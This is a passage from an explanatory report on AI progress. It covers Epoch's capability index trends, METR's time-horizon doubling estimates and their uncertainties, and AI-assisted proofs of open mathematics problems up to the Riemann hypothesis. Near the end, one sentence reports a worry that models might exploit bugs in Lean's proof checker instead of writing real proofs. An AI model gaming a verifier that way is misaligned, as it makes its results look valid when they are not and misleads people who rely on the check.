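| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount every year |
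| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | A rate that keeps rising, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | A rate that doubles at regular intervals |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite growth by the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's error in predicting the scores of models released in the following months. It then added one more model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the six months after each fit.

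Epoch AI ran the comparison on four versions of the data. One contained only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had one value for each day, and one of these filled the gaps between records with a gradual rise so that frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also left out a little of the data at a time to see whether that changed which curve fit best.

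Separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best forecasts across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. A single line was outperformed on all three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating also forecast well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, and the data left open whether the rate had risen once or was still rising. Epoch AI had already acknowledged in its summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break.

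The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose the candidates in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had arrived and done well. Testing on later data guards against curves that are too flexible, but a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known where to split the series.

### Why three measures sped up and one did not

Epoch AI links the acceleration to models beginning to write out their reasoning, companies relying more on reinforcement learning, and models using more computation to answer each question. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the study can't show how much each one contributed.

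On WeirdML, the single line forecast best. The shortage of early data may be one reason. Epoch AI also suspects that recent reinforcement learning did not prepare models for the test's limits on attempts and tools. WeirdML is a coding test, so the speed-up may not even extend to all of coding.

Epoch AI warns that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. It adds that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check. The three measures overlap because the ECI includes mathematics and software benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures would be.

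Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics and software, but they can't show which field has progressed faster since 2023. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A model with a mathematics score of 170 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the way these scores are calculated makes them unsuitable for judging long-term trends in a field. They can still show that Astra is better at mathematics than at software for a model of its general level.

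### How large the break was

The rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models come from a later Epoch AI estimate using data up to September 2026. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

If the best score had kept to the older line, it would have reached about 146 by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which the older line would not have reached for more than another four years. None of this would meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, but four years is a large error for anyone who had planned around the older line.

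The size of the break depends on where the series begins. The later analysis starts with GPT-4, which was about three points above the line that Epoch AI drew through it and its successors. Starting with an unusually strong model makes progress look slow for a while afterwards. The earlier analysis, which started in December 2021, gave a rate of 8 points a year before the break and a 1.9-fold speed-up after it, compared with 2.3-fold in the later one.

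In the same extended data, DeepMind's Gopher scored 104 in December 2021 and GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, a gain of 17 points a year. This rate is very uncertain because Gopher's score could be from 82 to 110. Still, progress may have slowed after GPT-4 in 2023, and part of the acceleration in 2024 may have been a return to an earlier pace.

### Whether the leaders of November 2026 left the line

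Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and all of them scored within about two points of the trend line. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points above the line's value of 168 on November 9, 2026. That gap was nearly three times the largest earlier one, and the line would not reach 174 until mid-April 2027. The score was at the upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record, which ran from 164 to 174.

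By AI Impacts' formula, this was still a small discontinuity of about two months. Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, a gain that took 67 days instead of the roughly 129 expected at 14 points a year.

Bogaart and colleagues noted that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the trend but cautioned that its score was only one data point. GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it, so the high score was not peculiar to one company. But part of the rise made up for slow progress over the summer. In mid-August, the best score on Epoch AI's list was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, two points below the trend line.

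The change of method also makes the comparison less certain, because Epoch AI fitted the line to scores from the old method. Perfect scores are a particular difficulty because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. Epoch AI counts them as 99.9%. With a steepness of 0.1, a model's ability must be 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty for an expected score of 99.9%, but only 46 points above it for 99%. The choice of cutoff can therefore greatly affect the ability scores of the strongest models, which have the most benchmark scores near the maximum. Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new ability scores do depend on this choice.

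Looking at each company's trend separately suggests one explanation for the high scores. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong argued that only OpenAI's models had begun improving faster in 2024. They then led for so long that OpenAI's trend and the overall trend were almost the same. Anthropic's rate of improvement about doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning had reached Anthropic later. This would be an alternative to the popular explanation that AI coding agents had begun to speed up AI development.

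Epoch AI's scores fit this account of Anthropic. The company's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with no clear change in 2024. It then rose by about 24 points a year until Claude Fable 5.2. But OpenAI's recent pace was also above the line. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 174 in November, a rise of roughly 21 points a year. A delayed start at Anthropic can't explain OpenAI's pace, although the change of method may account for a point or two of the gain.

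A model with a higher index score also isn't necessarily better at useful work. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate their ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two leaders and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

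The ECI is therefore good evidence against a single constant rate since GPT-4. From September 2024 to the summer of 2026, its scores fit a constant rate very well, at more than twice the earlier pace. There may have been a second break in November 2026, but there are too few scores to establish it. If the trend still holds, the best score should be about 170 at the start of 2027, and a score above 176 would fall outside the 90% range. The trend line will reach Claude Fable 5.2's score by mid-April. If no model has passed 174 by then, Claude Fable 5.2 will look like a model that arrived early, as GPT-4 did.

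## The length of tasks that models can complete

The Epoch Capabilities Index can't compare GPT-2 with a current model, and its points mean little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. METR's time horizon solves both problems by expressing a model's ability in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls this link to an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart.

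### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 set has 228 tasks, which take a person from seconds to about 30 hours. A short task may only require looking up a fact. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes a long one, speeding up a Python program by using a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. Every task has written instructions, a place to submit the result and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

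METR then times skilled people on the tasks, usually with about four attempts at each. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

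Next, each model attempts the tasks several times without human help. Its time horizon depends only on whether it succeeds, not on how long it takes, so a time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model can work for two hours.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a time horizon of one hour and a β of 1, the formula gives these values:

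| Human time | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

The same curve gives the time horizon for any other success rate. METR's formula for the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives 15 minutes in this example. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons. METR calculates both from the same two fitted constants for each model, so they are not separate measurements. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its extra successes there flatten the whole curve.

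A model with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks tends to solve some of them nearly every time and others almost never. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, they had the same outcome in 83%. Since tasks of the same length vary this much, the fitted curve can't be used to tell whether models fail on long tasks because mistakes accumulate as they work. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), that requires repeated runs of the same task.

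### From GPT-2 to current models

METR plots each model's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against its release date. It then fits a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the time horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

METR's time-horizon series is the only widely used one that runs from GPT-2 to current models. Unlike a percentage score, human time can cover such a range, as long as METR can find tasks that are short or long enough. The time horizon has doubled nearly 15 times, from 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 to 17 hours 25 minutes, the longest on the 228 tasks.

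METR did not retest the oldest models in January 2026, so a line from GPT-2 to the present combines results from two somewhat different sets of tasks.

### How the doubling time changed

METR has published three main estimates of the doubling time. A doubling time in months converts to yearly growth as follows:

growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time)

| METR's estimate | Period | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth a year |
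|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 revision | From 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |

The March 2025 paper already noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024. In a post published with it, also called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR said that the exact numbers depended on the choice of tasks and people, but that it was fairly confident of one to four doublings a year, or twofold to 16-fold growth. Both later estimates are near the upper end of that range.

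The January 2026 revision made the acceleration clearer, but it was not an independent test. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the old and new sets have 155 tasks in common. The estimate also depends on how the data are fitted. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for a straight line through the revised data, probably because the line includes earlier models. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth a year, compared with 17-fold for a doubling time of 89 days.

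METR published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The update includes tasks that would take people much longer than those in the earlier sets. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

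That figure allows a rough check of the three doubling times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models in early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra came out 18 months later. By then, the time horizon would have reached about 5 hours if it had doubled every seven months, 28 hours if every 3.6 months, and 63 hours if every 89 days. If a work week is 40 hours, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of eight, while the two faster trends were each within a factor of two. Because the tasks changed in between, the comparison can't show which of the faster trends is more accurate.

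METR wrote in March 2025 that if the seven-month doubling trend continued for two to four more years, AI agents could do many kinds of week-long tasks. On METR's tasks, models reached that length in about a year and a half.

The time horizon therefore supports a version of both descriptions of AI progress, steady and rapid. Since 2024 it has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, and the November estimate shows no sign of further acceleration. But that rate is about tenfold a year, compared with threefold from 2019 to 2024. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have been far too low within two years.

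### Tasks that require judgement

METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring, so rapid growth on them could overstate progress on other work. METR addressed this in the November update by adding more open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research.

In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR to use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. That sounds worse than METR's own ratings, which put newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar." A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar." The best designs now seem close to usable, though still short of what METR would want from a colleague.

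In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

These results are good evidence that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but much poorer evidence about the pace of improvement. There are only a few judgement tasks, and a rise from "clearly below" to "borderline above" cannot be compared numerically with tenfold growth in task length. The rise may even be a large gain for one year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

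The trend is also hard to extend to other kinds of work, because a time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks. But they cite earlier work by METR that found only a weak relationship for video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In those fields, success falls so little with task length that the 50% point may be almost arbitrary. The finding of tenfold growth a year therefore applies to well-specified technical tasks, and nobody has yet measured a comparable rate for work that depends on judgement.

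### Why estimates for the strongest models are uncertain

The estimated time horizon of a single model can be imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the latest rate.

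The main cause was a shortage of tasks the model could not do. The set included 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

METR calculates the interval by randomly sampling task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and fitting the curve again for each sample. Few failures mark the upper limit of the model's ability, so a sample that omits some of them can give a very long time horizon. This makes the interval lopsided. Its upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate, which is only 2.3 times the lower end.

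METR had already tried to address this problem in its January revision, which increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and narrowed the intervals for the models of the time. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that only five of the 31 had measured human times, while the rest relied on estimates. The November update added still longer tasks, which the strongest models are more likely to fail, but Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are also estimates. Replacing the estimates by paying several experts to spend weeks on every task would be slow and expensive.

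*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to test how errors in the human times affect the time horizons. METR treats each human time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals of the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

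METR also discards failed human attempts. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, because someone who gives up after five hours would presumably have needed longer to succeed. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. At the latest rate, models' time horizons grow that much in one to two months.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because, if METR had underestimated every human time by half, correcting the error would double every time horizon and move the line on the logarithmic chart up without making it steeper. Even with a 10% error in a doubling time of 3.6 months, growth would be between eightfold and 13-fold a year, well above the rate in the March 2025 paper.

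However, an error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would cause such an error. If it did, typical engineers would need longer for those tasks than the recorded times suggest. METR would then have underestimated the time horizons of recent models, and the true growth would be faster than its estimate.

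### Whether every tenfold increase is equally large

A straight line on METR's chart suggests that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an improvement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the 228 tasks and 26 models. They used the models' successes and failures to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compared that with the time humans take. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data.

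The curve was nearly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A small gain in ability is therefore enough for a model to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain.

To check that the bend was real, the two statisticians divided the tasks into five groups of related families. They fitted their curves to four groups at a time and predicted results on the fifth. Both versions of their method predicted more accurately than METR's straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came largely from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided.

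GPT-4's time horizon of about 4 minutes is in the flat range, so part of the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was unusually easy to achieve. The exact ratio between their time horizons is therefore a poor measure of how much more capable GPT-5 was.

The flat range probably didn't exaggerate the acceleration of 2024, although models were moving through it at about that time. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so the faster growth on METR's chart can't be just a product of the flat range. METR had in effect plotted ability by drawing a straight line through that range, even though some of its numbers were inaccurate as time horizons.

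Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason for the relationship to stay straight for longer tasks. If it has another flat range above 30 hours, models could pass through that range very quickly without becoming much more capable. In a steep range, progress would seem to stall even if models kept improving.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. A time horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 400 hours, or ten work weeks, after another year at the latest rate, but to a little over three work weeks if it returned to doubling every seven months.

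### How the tasks differ from real work

The most common criticism of the time horizon is that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

METR's own ratings support part of this criticism. It scored the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features of real work that make a task less tidy. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that models did worse on the messier tasks. It acknowledges that its tasks differ systematically from real work because they are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope, and require little outside context. An employee's five-hour task often depends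 on months of knowledge about a company's software and customers.

A time horizon of 40 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an employee does in a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons on the companies' own work are far shorter than estimates based on METR's chart.

METR does not claim that its numbers translate directly into time saved at work. It says that estimating how much an AI with a given time horizon speeds up a person's work would require much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools. METR's case for the chart is about the trend, which the criticism weakens less. If messy work made every model's time horizon ten times shorter, the doubling time would stay the same. To undermine the trend, critics would have to show that the gap between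 models' performance on METR's tasks and on real work has widened as models improved. That could well happen if companies concentrate their training on tasks that a program can check, but too few of METR's tasks are messy to settle the question.

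## Reports of open problems solved by AI

Benchmarks and time horizons measure AI on tasks that people have already done. Reports of solved open problems are more like medical case reports, which describe single patients in detail. One good case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. In November 2025 the best cases were small results that a specialist might have obtained in days, and a year later they included the Riemann hypothesis.

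### Solutions that were already in the literature

Thomas Bloom maintains a website that tracks the more than one thousand problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a misrepresentation. His website labels a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found older papers that contained solutions. Weil deleted the post.

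The searches were useful, because an earlier answer can be hard to find when it uses the vocabulary of another field. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), which Weil co-wrote, describes the model as often uniquely effective at literature search, and its chapter on that subject includes part of the paper's work on Erdős problems. But finding a proof is a different ability from inventing one, and anyone who reports a solution now has to rule out an earlier publication.

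### What GPT-5 contributed to research

The same paper, dated November 20, 2025, presents four new mathematical results that GPT-5 helped produce. They concern Erdős problems, algorithms that must make decisions before seeing all their input, the number of small patterns inside tree-shaped networks, and networks that change over time. The human authors guided the model, checked the proofs, and called the results "modest in scope."

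One of their experiments involved gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper examined how large the steps can be if each one is to bring no more improvement than the one before. Its first version proved that this condition always holds for steps up to 1/L and can fail for steps above 1.75/L, where L measures how sharply the function's slope can change. The second version proved that the condition holds for all steps up to 1.75/L.

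Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. After about 17 minutes, the model produced a correct proof for steps up to 1.5/L, which closed two-thirds of the gap. Bubeck thought some experts could have done this in hours and most in a few days. Unreleased OpenAI models that could reason for a few hours found the full answer without seeing the first version.

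A hint from a person could determine whether a model solved a problem. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole, and it wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. Someone who did not already know the answer might have accepted this reply, but Lupsasca started again with the simpler equation for flat space. The model solved that, then solved the original problem in 18 minutes.

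### The first new Erdős solutions

In January 2026, number 728 became the first Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature that AI solved more or less on its own. The problem is to determine when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing proofs in Lean, produced the solution after people had commented on a first attempt. People also had to decide what Erdős had meant, because the original wording allowed trivial answers.

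Later in the spring, Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1202. The problem starts with the whole numbers up to some limit and a large set of primes. For each prime, one chooses half of the possible remainders and strikes out every number that leaves one of them. The problem asks whether this must remove most of the numbers, and the answer is no. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, the problem is also on Ben Green's list of open problems, so at least one leading specialist had considered it worth solving. Many other Erdős problems had received little attention.

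### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid does better, with a count that grows like

n^(1 + c ÷ log log n)

where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n increases, so even the grid only slightly outperforms the row. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid.

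According to OpenAI's *Milestone* page, a company model disproved this 80-year-old conjecture on May 20, 2026. Bloom had listed it among the ten most important Erdős problems a month earlier. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist whom OpenAI had asked for comment, wrote that no previous AI proof had come close to the standard of this one. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, whom OpenAI had asked to check the proof, called the disproof the only interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously.

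OpenAI did not name the model but reported that it had worked without human help. People then rewrote the proof so it was clear enough to publish. Mathematicians understood it well enough that one of them soon improved the new bound. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Gowers later said the model had relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans," but that no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

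### The Jacobian conjecture

In the summer of 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was then 87 years old. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and calculate a new list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. The conjecture stated that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Alpöge's post about the counterexample drew 40 million views.

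Results of this kind are unusually easy to check, even without knowing how the model found the example. A reader can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. The example is in three or more dimensions, so it does not settle the two-dimensional case.

By August, OpenAI's Astra had also constructed a group that is not sofic, meaning roughly that it can't be approximated arbitrarily closely by rearrangements of finite sets. Mathematicians had not known whether such a group existed. The construction answered half of another problem on Green's list.

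### "Take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis"

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. The points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. In 1859, Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros that matter for this have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line.

Jarred Sumner, a non-mathematician at Anthropic, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This led to a partial result in August 2026. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. The proof that followed in November did not come from Sumner's request.

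According to Anthropic, Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's arguments. Sumner's later messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going." The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. The proof combined a paper from 2000 by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by several other number theorists.

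Copies of Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new, the step missing from the 2025 Erdős announcement. Two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts examined the proof. Claude also worked with another Anthropic employee on a version in Lean, so the proof was checked by machine as well.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that even an optimist could see no path from them to a proof. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not have been enough, because a vanishingly small share could still have been off it.

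### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, presented a proof that singularities can form in finite time.

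Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes proof. On September 1, the company heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other important questions. The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. If all of them had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for a combined total of about a century. The computing power cost millions of dollars.

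The extent of the human contribution to the proof is disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, making extensive use of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had a breakthrough on August 15. Their work extended a research programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs that several related equations can develop singularities when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

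The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained the method, which is to repeatedly add small, rapidly varying ripples to a flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each ripple exponentially, so that it dominates by the time the next one is added. Tao noted that the arguments contained significant AI input, which the two authors had spent weeks reworking into an acceptable form.

According to Buckmaster, OpenAI acknowledged that it had sent its first prompt only after hearing about this work, and its team used a similar approach. OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model had not looked up user data. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had been trained on the drafts that the pair had entered into Codex, and got no answer. Even without access to the drafts, OpenAI knew from the rumours that the problem might be within reach.

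Lean confirmed the theorem, but that does not make the written proof reliable. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. People who study the written proof are therefore not studying the argument that Lean checked.

On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger Navier–Stokes theorem, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Tao (2026) described the strategy as broadly clear in a post the same day, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one. The paper still needed considerable work to reach a professional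 standard of writing. Their companion proof with Matei Coiculescu, for fluids without viscosity, was already readable.

Such details matter because this problem was valuable mostly for the ideas a solution might require. Engineers can already simulate fluids without knowing the answer. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

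### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. The most important one concerned a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, but could not rule out a sequence of zeros that came ever closer to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states that for some fixed number θ below 1,

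no zero has a real part greater than θ

If every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part at most θ, the error in the best estimate of the number of primes up to x grows roughly like x^θ. Any θ below 1 is therefore a great improvement on what people could prove before, and the Riemann hypothesis is the case θ = 1/2. Claude's August result covered two-thirds of the zeros, but the rest could still have real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The later result covered all of them, though it did not prove that they lie on the line with real part 1/2.

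In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford called the proof AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far "by quite a margin." Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from it.

Experts understood the proof by mid-October and found that it introduced no new concepts. It combined familiar ideas, including techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech had pioneered, in a way that no one had tried. In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel had been puzzled that AI had not made connections of this sort.

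OpenAI named no human authors. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes, so people seem to have contributed little beyond choosing the problems and building the model. On November 12, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noted that no one had yet run the standard tests on many of the accompanying Lean files.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

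In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made in about 2009. It states that if a low-degree polynomial in many two-valued variables stays between 0 and 1 but varies appreciably, then at least one variable must substantially influence its value.

This matters for quantum computing because such a polynomial gives the probability that a quantum algorithm answers yes. An ordinary computer can look up the influential variables one at a time and soon predict the answer for most inputs. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer needs.

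The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean certified the proof. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had worked through and understood the argument.

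### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an internal Anthropic model. There was no ordinary paper; the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof only eight days before. By the next day, volunteers had answered all of them, as Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

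- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained identical proof files.
- Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that used only Mathlib. This rules out a proof that quietly redefines a term to make the theorem trivial.
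- Is every step valid? Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several programs to check the proof mattered because any one of them could have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026 and found some in Lean's own checker. People began to worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had never seen one try this unprompted. Breitner had just finished con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false theorem, and it also accepted Alpöge's proof.

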